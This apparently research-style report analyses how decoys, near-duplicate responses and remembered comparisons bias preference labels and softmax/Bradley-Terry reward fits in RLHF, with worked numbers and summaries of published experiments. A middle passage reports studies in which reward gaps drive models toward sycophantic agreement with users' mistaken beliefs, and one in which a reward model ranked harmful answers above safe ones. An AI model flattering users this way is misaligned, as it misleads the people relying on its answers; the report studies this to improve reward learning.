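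Another 37 people saw the same paths plus two more on the right, with the same length and number of turns as the original right-hand path. The softmax model predicted that the share choosing the left path would fall to 23%. The share would stay at 47.5% if people treated the three right-hand paths as one option. The actual share was 41%, which differed significantly from the softmax prediction but not from 47.5%.

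By this measure, the three right-hand paths together attracted people as much as about 1.3 separate options would. Fitting a softmax model to these choices would repeat, with human data, the error that Xu and colleagues describe. The fitted rewards would imply that about two-thirds of people prefer the left path to a single right-hand path, although slightly under half chose the left path in the control condition.

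With 37 people, though, the 41% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The significance tests also treated the 47.5% from the control condition as exact, although it came from 40 people. And it is easy to see that two paths on a grid are similar, whereas labellers have to read two responses before they can tell that both make the same point.

Real responses of the same kind also differ in quality, which should make the error smaller. Someone who wants an informative answer may like one of three GPT-4 responses much more than the other two. Offering all three makes it more likely that people will find one they like, so some who would otherwise have chosen the concise response might switch. The more the responses differ in ways that matter to people, the closer their choices come to the softmax prediction. The error is ln 3 when people see no difference among the three.

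Data on films and food show that people's tastes for similar options are correlated. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) used existing ratings and rankings to fit a model that allows for such correlations. In the Netflix data, the estimated correlation between people's liking for *Spider-Man* and for *Spider-Man 2* was 0.56, whereas the softmax model assumes it is zero.

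Allowing for these correlations barely improved predictions of which of two options a person would prefer. Accuracy rose from about 66% to 68% on one sushi dataset and hardly changed for jokes and films. We would expect little gain here, because near-duplicates do no harm in a choice between two options. The models differed more clearly when the researchers used them to choose a sushi menu. For a menu of two, the softmax model picked fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, while the model with correlations picked tuna and sea urchin, which people tend to love or hate.

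Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also prove that, in their model, these correlations can be learned from choices of the best of three responses but not from pairwise choices. Larger choice sets therefore contain information about which responses people see as substitutes, but fitting the softmax model to them discards that information and also produces the wrong rewards.

### Real projects with the vulnerable format

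The problem arises only when labellers pick one response from three or more, the developer fits a softmax model to the top choice, and the set contains unequal numbers of each kind of response. An early OpenAI project met the first two conditions. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had labellers choose the best of four continuations or summaries, because showing more options at once saves time spent reading the prompt. They write that pairs of similar outputs "play a large role" in their training, since the samples come from a single model.

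The project doesn't seem to have suffered a large reversal. When the task was to continue a text with positive sentiment or vivid description, labellers preferred the tuned model's output to the original model's at least 86% of the time. But these labellers were all judging the same quality, so they had less reason to split into groups with opposite tastes. Nobody varied the number of similar outputs in a set, so a smaller distortion could have gone unnoticed.

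Ziegler and colleagues also compared models by showing labellers two outputs from each. This avoids the problem because equal numbers of each kind make the error term ln(2/2), which is zero.

Developers still use the same formula. *STAIF* (2026), a method for training models to follow complex instructions, applies it to one positive response and several negative ones. This should do little harm if nearly everyone would prefer the positive response, because the error then shrinks a large gap without reversing it.

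The risk is greater when people disagree about values and the model mostly gives one kind of answer. Zhang and colleagues found that, with ordinary sampling, only 15% of sets of four responses contained at least one that reflected traditional values. When such a response appears, the other three will usually be of the other kind. If the people who like those three see them as interchangeable, a softmax fit would score the traditional response higher unless at least 75% of labellers preferred the other kind.

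Zhang and colleagues prompted for varied responses in their own dataset, which raised the figure from 15% to 60% and should also reduce the near-duplicate error. Some of the error could remain in the first-turn sets, where the default response may resemble one of the three varied ones. If it does, those two will split their supporters, and a softmax fit will score both too low relative to the others, by up to ln 2 (about 0.69).

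## How far would a decoy move the learned reward?

A decoy distorts a reward model by changing what labellers choose, whereas near-duplicates distort it even when every labeller chooses sensibly. The size of the error from a decoy therefore depends on how many choices change and in which direction. The following illustration uses invented numbers, because this report has no measurements from real labelling, to show how an error in the labels would affect the reward and then the tuned model.

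Suppose that labellers who see only A and B choose each of them half the time. When a slightly worse version of A joins the set, 55% choose A, 40% choose B and 5% choose the decoy. A softmax model fitted to these choices gives

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.40} \approx 0.32$$

The correct gap between A's and B's rewards is zero. With a gap of 0.32, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that A would beat B 58% of the time in a pair. The decoy's reward is ln 11, or about 2.4, below A's, so the reward model correctly scores the decoy as bad, and its only error is the gap between A and B.

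Few labels have to change to produce this error. If IIA held, a decoy with 5% of the choices would take them equally from A and B, leaving each with 47.5%. Compared with that split, 7.5 labels in every hundred move from B to A.

Splitting each choice into pairs gives the same answer, because A beats B in 55 records and B beats A in 40. With full rankings, the result depends on the 5% of labellers who put the decoy first. They probably like what it has in common with A, so they would rank A second. Then 60% of labellers would place A above B, and the gap would grow to 0.41. If they all ranked B second instead, the gap would be 0.20.

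A five-point rise is much smaller than the 14 to 24 points found in consumer experiments with numerical attributes, but much larger than the shift of about one point among wine shoppers.

### When the errors cancel

A slightly worse version of B should have the opposite effect. Suppose it gives B 55% of the choices and A 40%. If half of the sets contain a decoy near A and half contain one near B, each response gets 47.5% overall and the fitted gap is zero. If 80% of the decoys are near A, A gets 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 40 = 52% and B gets 43%. The fitted gap is then ln(52/43), or about 0.19, which is 60% of the error when every decoy is near A.

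In practice, labellers rarely judge the same two responses many times, so any cancelling of decoy errors has to happen mostly across prompts. The reward model learns from features that recur, such as whether a response is a full explanation or a short checklist. If the decoy resembles the explanation for one prompt and the checklist for the next, the two errors push the reward for each style in opposite directions. The errors add up only if decoys tend to resemble the same style across prompts.

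Decoys could be more common in one style than another for ordinary reasons. If a model answers with an explanation 80% of the time and makes mistakes equally often in both styles, 80% of its flawed responses will be explanations. Long explanations also leave more room for error, so they could supply most of the decoys even if the model used both styles equally. A similar imbalance could arise if a developer samples responses from a strong model and from a smaller one trained to imitate it.

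However, a style that supplies many decoys will probably also supply many near-duplicates, which pull the reward the other way. A common style could therefore gain or lose reward, depending on how often labellers see its extra versions as worse and how often as equally good.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) argues that reward learning should perform well on unbalanced datasets, and that adding a close copy of an existing response should not change the learned reward much. This robustness would help with copies, but it would not undo the effect of a decoy, because the decoy changes the labellers' choices between A and B before the algorithm receives the data.

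### What training does with the gap

The last step of RLHF can turn a small gap in reward into a large difference in behaviour. For the training objective described at the start, with a penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting from the original model, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The odds of producing A instead of B are the original odds multiplied by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is 0.1, this multiplier is the fitted odds raised to the tenth power. It is about 24 for a fitted preference of 55 to 40 and about 7 for one of 52 to 43.

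The table assumes that the original model produces A and B equally often. In the last two rows, only one set in five contains a decoy, and labellers choose A and B equally often in the other four.

| Sets that labellers see | Choices of A to B | Fitted gap | Policy's odds of A to B, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contain a decoy, half of them near A | 47.5 to 47.5 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| All contain a decoy, 80% near A | 52 to 43 | 0.19 | 7 to 1 |
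| All contain a decoy near A | 55 to 40 | 0.32 | 24 to 1 |
| One in five contains a decoy, all near A | 51 to 48 | 0.06 | 1.8 to 1 |
| One in five contains a decoy, 80% near A | 50.4 to 48.6 | 0.04 | 1.4 to 1 |

The last two rows are more realistic, since many choice sets won't contain a suitable decoy. Even in those rows, the policy produces A between 59% and 65% of the time, when it should produce A and B equally often.

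The starting odds may not be equal. If most decoys are near A because the model already favors A's style by 4 to 1, the odds in the second row become 27 to 1.

These results depend heavily on the weight $\beta$. With a weight of 1, the odds in the third row would be only 1.4 to 1, the same as the fitted preference. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a study of how reward models come to favour certain formatting, used a weight of 0.1 for direct preference optimisation and an initial weight of 0.01 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. At 0.01, the formula gives odds of about 38 to 1 even for the last row. Real training is unlikely to get that far, because the formula describes a fully converged policy and developers stop earlier. Weights are also hard to compare between projects, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

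The best evidence that a bias in the reward predicts how the policy changes comes from research on a different bias, sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The responses that agreed had the higher average reward on about 30–40% of the prompts.

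They then had another model answer each prompt several times and kept the answer with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers led to more sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less on the others. This supports the claim that a reward gap affects behaviour, but not the claim that labels cause the gap, because the experiment did not trace the gap back to particular labels.

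Selecting the highest-scoring answer in this way uses no penalty weight and depends only on the order of the rewards. If every explanation had a reward of 0.32 and every checklist a reward of 0, four random answers would include at least one explanation 94% of the time, and the developer would then always keep an explanation. A gap of 0.04 would have the same effect. In practice, rewards also vary within each style. When that variation is much larger than the gap, the gap changes which answer is selected only if the top rewards are otherwise close.

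Shapira and colleagues also show that the policy's behaviour changes most when the original model is about equally likely to give either kind of answer. If the original model almost never writes checklists for a certain kind of question, a reward gap in favour of explanations will have little effect on its answers.

### Random mistakes shrink gaps, and decoys shift them

Developers expect labels to contain mistakes, and random mistakes are fairly harmless. Suppose 90% of labellers prefer A to B, which gives a reward gap of 2.2, but one label in five is reversed at random. A then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded comparisons, and the gap shrinks to about 1.05. If labellers are evenly split, the same mistakes leave the recorded split at 50%. Random mistakes shrink gaps towards zero, but they can't reverse one unless more than half of the labels are wrong.

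A decoy shifts the reward gap between A and B in one direction. If it always adds 0.32 in A's favour, a gap of zero becomes 0.32, and a gap of 0.2 in B's favour becomes 0.12 in A's. The reward model would then wrongly rank A above B whenever labellers comparing the two alone chose B between 50% and 58% of the time.

As with near-duplicates, collecting more labels doesn't correct the error, because everyone who judges the same set sees the same decoy. Varying the third response could help if decoys near A and decoys near B balance out.

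Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, simulated random mistakes by reversing labels in four public preference datasets, then trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. As they reversed more labels, the models' predicted probabilities clustered around 50%, as the arithmetic suggests. They describe performance as unaffected until 30–40% of labels are reversed. This slightly overstates the models' robustness, because at 30% the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, depending on the dataset and the model.

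Consistent errors can have a much larger effect. *From Lists to Emojis* started with about 71,600 comparisons and removed every response containing the formatting under study. It then added comparisons in which a response with a list beat the same response without one. On test pairs that were identical except for the list, a reward model trained without these additions scored the version with the list higher 51% of the time. Adding about 100 comparisons raised this to 71.5%, and adding about 500, or 0.7% of the dataset, raised it to 77.5%.

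A decoy bias would probably be harder to learn than the list bias. The responses in each added comparison differed only in the list, so nothing else could explain the label, and the researchers had removed the data that might have contradicted those labels. With a decoy, A and B differ in many ways, and the decoy changes only some of the choices between them. The experiment shows that the number of bad labels does not reliably predict how much harm they do, but 0.7% is not an estimate of how many decoys it would take to bias the reward.

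Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same calculation to another possible bias. They suggest that labellers under sustained stress may come to prefer emotionally validating responses. If this affects a fifth of the labels and raises the chance of choosing such a response by 15 points, the overall rate at which it is chosen rises from 50% to 53%. The reward gap is then 0.12, which gives odds of about 3.3 to 1 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Their numbers are also illustrative, and they have no evidence yet that the bias exists. But their calculation shows that any influence that consistently moves close choices in one direction would have the same effect as a decoy.

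Some systematic labelling errors have little effect on a reward model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded labels instead of simple choices, and systematically shifting the grades barely changed performance on two benchmarks. This may be because someone who consistently overstates how much better a response is can still be right about which one is better. A decoy, however, can change which response the labeller prefers.

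Methods for coping with bad labels often assume that they are rare. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024), add a separate error term to the reward gap in each comparison:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B + \delta)}}$$

In the illustration, $\delta$ would be 0.32 for every set with a decoy near A. Their method estimates the rewards and the error terms together, with a penalty that keeps most of the error terms at zero. They prove that it can recover the true reward if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. Decoys that appear through ordinary sampling would affect a roughly constant proportion of the labels, so the guarantee wouldn't apply. The affected labels would also be hard to identify individually, since a preference for A in a close comparison looks reasonable.

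### Would a developer notice?

Developers usually check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the proportion of held-out comparisons in which it scores the chosen response higher. An experiment by Wu, separate from the one in which people defended responses they had rejected, suggests that this measure can miss substantial damage to the model.

Wu randomly reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels on the 160,800 training comparisons in Anthropic's dataset. He trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on each version of the data, then tested them on 8,552 comparisons with their original labels. He measured accuracy and the average margin by which the chosen response outscored the rejected one.

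The margin halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts halving at 25% for small gaps. Accuracy fell much more slowly, as the figures below show.

| Labels reversed at random | Fall in pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged when the margin halves, which is fair for the first row but less so for the third. Reversing half of the labels at random leaves nothing to learn, so the fall of 17.4 points is everything the model had learned beyond guessing. A fall of 4.5 points is about a quarter of that. Wu also estimates that 10–15% of the dataset's original labels are wrong, so the true error rates were higher than those in the table.

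It also mattered which labels were wrong. The reward model learned almost nothing useful when Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of comparisons with the smallest margins, but it learned much more when he reversed the 30% with the largest margins. This is worrying because decoys should have the most influence on close comparisons. It is also surprising, because a wrong label on a clear case ought to mislead the model more. However, Wu reversed all the close comparisons, whereas the decoy in the illustration changes only 7.5% of the labels.

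To test how corrupted rewards would affect the choice of responses, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Wu took the response that each corrupted reward model rated highest among up to 64 of these, and scored it with a reward model trained on the original labels. Choosing with an uncorrupted model raised this score by 0.335. The improvement shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%.

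Yet the corrupted models' own scores kept rising as they had more responses to pick from. This would happen with any scoring rule, even a random one, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four. A developer who watched only these scores would think selection was working. Wu's test is limited because another reward model judged the results instead of people, and because he did not train a policy with reinforcement learning.

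A decoy bias could be just as hard to see in the accuracy figures. Suppose that in a tenth of test pairs, people prefer B 54% of the time but the reward model has learned to favour A. It would be right on 46% of those pairs instead of 54%, and its overall accuracy would fall by 0.8 points, about as much as it fell when Wu reversed 10% of the labels. If people have no preference between A and B, a bias towards A doesn't affect accuracy, because either prediction is right half the time.

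Wu could detect even 10% corruption by training several models on the corrupted data and comparing them with models trained on the original labels. A developer who suspects decoys has no clean labels to compare against unless labellers have also judged the same responses without the decoys.

Wu's threshold of a sixth of the labels describes how quickly random reversals weaken a reward model, so it doesn't show that a decoy bias affecting fewer labels would be harmless. In the illustration, changing 7.5% of the labels is enough to produce odds of 24 to 1. Wu reversed the labels himself, so the experiment also doesn't show that decoys affect labellers.

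A biased reward model can score better than an accurate one on held-out labels. If those labels come from sets with the same kinds of decoy, 58% of the labellers who choose A or B will choose A. A model that has learned the bias will predict these choices correctly 58% of the time, while one that correctly rates A and B as equally good will be right only half the time.

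## Do pairwise comparisons remove the problem?

With two responses on the screen, labellers have no third one to use as a reference point. A decoy has to appear beside its target, and a compromise needs a middle option, so neither effect can arise within a pair. The extra documents in Eickhoff's ranking task couldn't have influenced workers who saw only A and B. Pairs also stop near-duplicates from splitting their supporters' choices, which is why Xu and colleagues found the standard method sound when labellers compared two responses. (Two other training algorithms they tested, IL and SLiC, gave bad results even on pairs.)

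Pairs that developers split from a longer ranking, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, don't have these advantages. Labellers who see only two responses at a time may still remember earlier ones. The reward model also has to combine the choices of people who disagree, and the result can depend on which other responses are in the dataset.

### Labellers remember earlier comparisons

An option that people remember seems to matter less than one they can choose. In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) first showed 120 students five microwave ovens from a catalogue. Half of the students then chose between an Emerson and a larger Panasonic, both 35% off, and 43% chose the Panasonic. The other half could also choose a second, even larger Panasonic at 10% off, and 60% of them chose the first Panasonic. Both groups had seen the second Panasonic, so knowing about it can't explain the difference.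 The result was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that removing a decoy from the choice set helps even if labellers saw it recently.

But earlier options can still affect later choices, an effect Simonson and Tversky call background contrast. They had 100 students make five choices between computers. In the first three, extra memory cost $4 per kilobyte for half of the students and 50 cents for the other half. In the last two, it cost $2 per kilobyte for everyone. In those last two choices, 52% of the students who had seen the $4 price chose the computers with more memory, compared with 18% of those who had seen the 50-cent price.

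The same pattern appeared with gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or CDs. In the final choices, each extra coupon cost $10 in cash. Among students who had previously seen coupons at $5 each, 73% chose the gifts with more cash, compared with 47% of those who had seen them at $15. In another computer experiment, a single earlier comparison was enough to shift choices. When memory had been expensive in that comparison, 62% went on to choose the larger memory, compared with 32% when it had been cheap.

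The computer results may reflect sensible learning. Someone who has seen memory at $4 per kilobyte has reason to think $2 is a good price. The gift results are harder to defend as sensible, as Simonson and Tversky point out, because the rate at which an experimenter trades cash for coupons is no evidence of how much a person wants a book.

In the running example, A (9, 4) is three points more accurate than B (6, 8) but four points less brief. A labeller who has just compared (8, 2) with (7, 8), where gaining one point of accuracy means losing six of brevity, may think A's extra accuracy is well worth its length. After comparing (9, 6) with (4, 8), where gaining five points of accuracy means losing only two of brevity, the same labeller may find A too long.

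If a project shuffles its pairs, labellers will see the same pair after different earlier ones, and much of the effect should average out. It won't if most of the project's pairs involve a similar trade-off. Suppose a model's longer answers are usually only slightly more accurate than its shorter ones. Labellers would get used to long answers that add little accuracy, and might then overrate one that is clearly more accurate. The effect is probably weaker in labelling than in these experiments, because the experiments used prices and quantities, which make exchange rates easy to notice, while labellers read answers to unrelated prompts.

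### The rest of the dataset affects the fit

Even if labellers forgot each pair as soon as they had judged it, the other responses in the dataset could still affect how a reward model ranks two responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when labellers differ, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate against the other responses in the dataset. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it.

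The dripping-tap example again has three answers: a full explanation (A), a short checklist (B) and a copy of the explanation with a step missing (C). Suppose 60% of labellers rank them B, A, C and the other 40% rank them A, C, B. Everyone prefers A to C, and a majority prefers B to either explanation. Each labeller sees only pairs and always answers according to their own ranking.

| Comparison | Labellers who prefer the first | Prediction of the fitted model |
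|---|---|---|
| A against B | 40% | 58% |
| A against C | 100% | 82% |
| B against C | 60% | 78% |

A's average win rate is 70%, B's is 60% and C's is 20%, so A gets the highest reward. The fitted reward gap between A and B is about 0.31 in A's favour. If the dataset contained only A and B, the gap would be 0.41 in B's favour, so including C reverses their order even though no one's choice between A and B changes.

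The reversal happens because the model has only one reward per response and can't match all three percentages. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* derives the equation that the fitted rewards satisfy:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{y} p(x \succ y) = \lambda\, r(x) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y} \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+e^{r(y)}}$$

$m$ is the number of responses, $p(x \succ y)$ is the share of labellers who chose $x$ over $y$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of a penalty that keeps the rewards finite. The left side is the average win rate of $x$ in the data, and the last term is the average win rate the model predicts. When $\lambda$ is tiny, these averages are almost equal. In the table, the predictions for A are 58% and 82%, which average 70%, the same as the real shares. Both terms on the right increase with $r(x)$, so a response with a higher win rate always gets a higher reward.

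The proof assumes unlimited labels and an equal chance of comparing any two responses. Many projects compare only two responses per prompt, so no third response can distort the fit for that prompt. But a reward model also learns from features that recur across prompts. Its training data might compare explanations with checklists on one prompt, explanations with flawed explanations on another, and checklists with flawed explanations on a third. If the model learned a single reward for each kind of response, it would have to reconcile the same three percentages.

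Siththaranjan and colleagues show that even when people disagree, the fit ranks responses by their average value to people if each person's departures from that average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response. Many familiar distributions qualify, including the normal. The tap example doesn't meet the independence condition, because people who like A more than average also tend to like C more than average.

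Even a better fitting method could not always recover the average value of each response, because a comparison records which response someone prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for any deterministic method that uses only pairwise choices, even with unlimited data. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most would rather not read about grants for poorer students, but the few who need the grants would benefit greatly. The labels record what the majority prefers, but not that this preference is mild or that the information matters much more to the minority.

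The same researchers also trained reward models on Anthropic's dataset, in which labellers judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both. The ranking of the same two answers therefore depended on the training data. But the labelling criterion changed too, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a third response.

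The term IIA refers to two different properties, so a formula that implies one of them can still produce a ranking that depends on C. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) explains that in voting theory, IIA means that a group's ranking of A and B depends only on how its members rank those two. Any fitted Bradley-Terry model satisfies IIA in the choice-theory sense, but the fitting procedure fails the voting version, since comparisons with C changed the ranking of A and B.

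### Two colours, then three

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested whether this reversal also appears in a trained language model. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, for its favourite colour. The simulated population had the same pattern of preferences as the tap example. Three people in five ranked blue first, then red, then green, and the other two ranked red first, then green, then blue. The researchers drew 2,048 pairwise comparisons from this population, trained a reward model on them and tuned the language model with reinforcement learning.

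When the options were red and blue, the tuned model almost always answered blue, the majority's favourite. When the data also included green, it almost always answered red, even though the simulated population's preferences between red and blue had not changed.

As an alternative, the researchers propose a voting rule called a maximal lottery. A lottery is a set of probabilities for giving each response. It is maximal if, when we draw one response from it and one from any other lottery, people prefer the first at least half the time, counting a tie as half a win. If one response beats every other in a majority vote, voting theorists call it a Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery always picks it. Blue is the Condorcet winner in this example, with or without green.

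To approximate this rule, they trained another copy of the model by self-play. The model produces several answers, and each answer's reward is the average share of people who prefer it to the others in that batch. Green answers initially raise red's reward, as they do in the Borda count. But as the model stops answering green, red is compared mostly with blue, which 60% of people prefer. The self-play model answered blue almost every time in both conditions. When the researchers gave the population cyclic preferences, in which each colour beat one rival and lost to the other, self-play produced each colour about a third of the time, while ordinary RLHF settled on green alone.

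The researchers chose the preferences, so the experiment shows that training gives the result the arithmetic predicts, but not how often real labels have this pattern. They also set the penalty for drifting from the original model to zero, which helps explain why the switch from blue to red was so complete. Self-play wouldn't correct labels that a decoy had already distorted, because it takes the recorded preferences as given.

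### Copies of a response

The tap example also shows how near-duplicates can matter when labellers see only pairs. Suppose the dataset has $k$ copies of the flawed explanation C, and a share $p$ of labellers prefer the checklist. A beats B with probability $1-p$ and beats every copy of C, so its expected wins add up to $1-p+k$. B's add up to $p(1+k)$. A therefore gets the higher reward whenever

$$p < \frac{k+1}{k+2}$$

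With one copy of C, the checklist wins only if more than two-thirds of labellers support it. That threshold rises to three-quarters with two copies and 80% with three. A checklist supported by 70% of labellers would therefore win with one copy but lose with two, even though the second copy adds no information about what people want.

Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding a duplicate candidate doesn't change the winner. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* adapts this idea to rewards. For any tolerance $\delta$, however small, its definition requires some distance $\epsilon$ such that adding a response within $\epsilon$ of an existing one changes no existing reward by more than $\delta$. The new response's reward must also be within $\delta$ of the reward of the response it resembles. The definition applies when the recorded win rates match those of the whole population, so that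 a copy can't affect the rewards merely by supplying more data.

The paper proves that the standard Bradley-Terry fit fails this test and proposes a weighted version that passes it. The method represents responses as points in a space where similar responses are close together. Each response's weight is the fraction of the space that is nearer to it than to any other response in the dataset. The fit then multiplies the loss for each comparison by the weights of both responses.

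In the paper's example, three responses are at three corners of a square. The one at (1, 1) has a weight of 0.375. After a close copy is added at (0.9, 1), the original has a weight of 0.025 and the copy has 0.395, for a total of 0.42. The other two weights fall only slightly, from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24. The copy mostly takes weight from the response it resembles, so the pair has about as much influence on the fit as the original had alone.

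The paper tries both methods on one prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of labeller who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but art had the highest once the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted fit, the averages hardly changed. The researchers caution that this single case doesn't show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

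The weighting solves a narrower problem than the one in the tap example. If several copies of C share the weight of one, extra copies no longer raise the threshold much above two-thirds, but a 60% majority would still lose because of the first C. The method also assumes that people value similar responses similarly. A and C may be close together because they share most of their wording, yet the missing step could matter a lot to someone fixing a tap.

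### Why RLHF may still work

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, offer an explanation for why RLHF works as well as it does even though standard reward models can go against a majority. They argue that developers usually collect only one label per pair, so each comparison in the data has an outright winner. They prove that, with exactly one label for every pair, a response that beats all the others (a Condorcet winner) gets the highest reward, because it has the most wins. The fitted rewards also recover the full majority ranking if the labels are consistent with one.

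However, the "majority" for each pair in this theorem is the one person who labelled it. Suppose a different, randomly chosen labeller judges each of the three pairs in the tap example. A always beats C, so A beats both rivals whenever the labeller comparing A with B prefers A, which happens 40% of the time. B beats both only if two separate labellers choose it, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and the three rewards are equal. A is therefore slightly more likely than B to come first, even though B is the Condorcet winner in the population.

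The theorem also doesn't help much if the reward model learns from many similar prompts. Even with one label per pair on each prompt, there would be hundreds of labels comparing explanations with checklists, and the pooled shares would again be close to those in the table. The theorem applies to a fit that gives each response its own reward, but a neural network has to generalise across responses.

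Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental", because it results from saving money on labels. For projects that collect several labels per pair, they recommend replacing those labels with a single one for the majority's choice. The fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. In the tap example, B beats two, A beats one and C beats none, so B comes first however many copies of C there are. But third responses can still affect the ranking if no response beats all the others. The method also treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% one, so it loses information about how strongly the group leans.

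Whether the majority's favourite should always win is a separate question. If 60% of people prefer one response and 40% prefer another, a maximal lottery would give the first response every time. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a fairer model might produce the two responses in those proportions.

### What pairs cost

Developers use larger sets because they get more information each time a labeller reads a prompt. The pairwise comparisons within a ranking aren't independent, so it isn't obvious how much more a developer learns from a longer one. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* measures the benefit by how far the learned policy's reward falls short of the best possible. In this paper, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, their algorithm keeps the shortfall below a bound proportional to

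$$\frac{d}{T}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|S_t|}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features that describe a response, $T$ is the number of rankings and $|S_t|$ is the number of responses in ranking $t$. If every set has $K$ responses, this becomes $d/\sqrt{TK}$. Sets of eight would then need only a quarter as many rankings as sets of two to reach the same bound. The saving in labour would be smaller, since ranking eight responses takes longer than choosing between two. Their algorithm also selects the responses whose rewards it is most uncertain about, so the result doesn't apply directly to sets that a developer samples at random.

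This result was new. Earlier work, such as *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), had also analysed rankings of several responses, but according to Lee and colleagues, its guarantees did not improve with longer rankings and sometimes got worse.

The efficiency gain from larger sets depends on labellers ranking the responses. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) studied how many choices it takes to find an option close to the best. If people report only their favourite from each set, the number of choices needed grows at the same rate for large sets as for pairs. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) reached the same conclusion for learning a full ranking. Picking one response from four therefore has the weakest theoretical case for efficiency, and it is also the riskiest format because near-duplicates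 can reverse a softmax fit to those choices.

These efficiency results all assume the Plackett-Luce model, and therefore IIA. If the other responses in a set influence how labellers order A and B, longer rankings reduce the random error in the reward but not the bias. Which error matters more depends on the amount of data. In the earlier illustration, where one set in five contained a decoy near A, the bias in the reward gap was 0.06. When labellers are evenly split, the random error in a gap estimated from $n$ independent comparisons is about $2/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.2 for 100 comparisons and falls to 0.06 at about 1,100. A developer with 100 comparisons of explanations and checklists might therefore get a more accurate reward from larger sets, even if some contain decoys, while a developer with 10,000 would do better with pairs.

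## Do language models show decoy effects, and did they learn them from human labels?

The cost of collecting pairs would matter much less if language models did the judging, as they already do for part of the Skywork-Reward-V2 data. But this would avoid the decoy problem only if decoys affect models less than they affect people. Decoy effects in models might also be evidence of decoy effects in human labels, if the models learned them from human feedback. Since 2023, researchers have found decoy effects in some models but not in others, and the evidence about where the effects come from is mostly indirect.

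### Before and after tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) adapted the original attraction experiment for language models in *Instructed to Bias*. They asked models to choose between two frying pans, phones, cars or properties, each with a price and a quality rating. They then added a decoy for one of the two. They used four wordings and every order of the options, which gave 432 questions without a decoy and 5,184 with one.

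The researchers compared base models, trained only on large amounts of text, with versions that had received further training. For most, this was instruction tuning, which means training on example requests paired with good answers. One, DaVinci-003, also had RLHF. The table shows how many percentage points the target's share rose or fell when the decoy was present.

| Model | Further training | Target is the dearer option | Target is the cheaper option |
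|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (GPT-3) | None | −15 | −17 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instructions | −13 | −8 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instructions and RLHF | −2 | +8 |
| T5 | None | +2 | −15 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | −18 | +20 |
| Mistral | None | +3 | −5 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Instructions | +24 | −3 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or amplifies the bias. The most heavily tuned version of each model scored 2 to 35 points higher than its base model in five of six cases, but only three of the six tuned versions scored above zero.

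A rising score doesn't always mean that a decoy effect has appeared. The base DaVinci model chose the last option almost every time. The researchers tested every order of the options, so a model that always chose the last one would pick the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, giving a score of −17. With cheaper targets, DaVinci-003 scored 25 points higher than DaVinci, but about two-thirds of that rise only brings the score back to zero. That part of the rise probably occurred because DaVinci-003 no longer chose by position.

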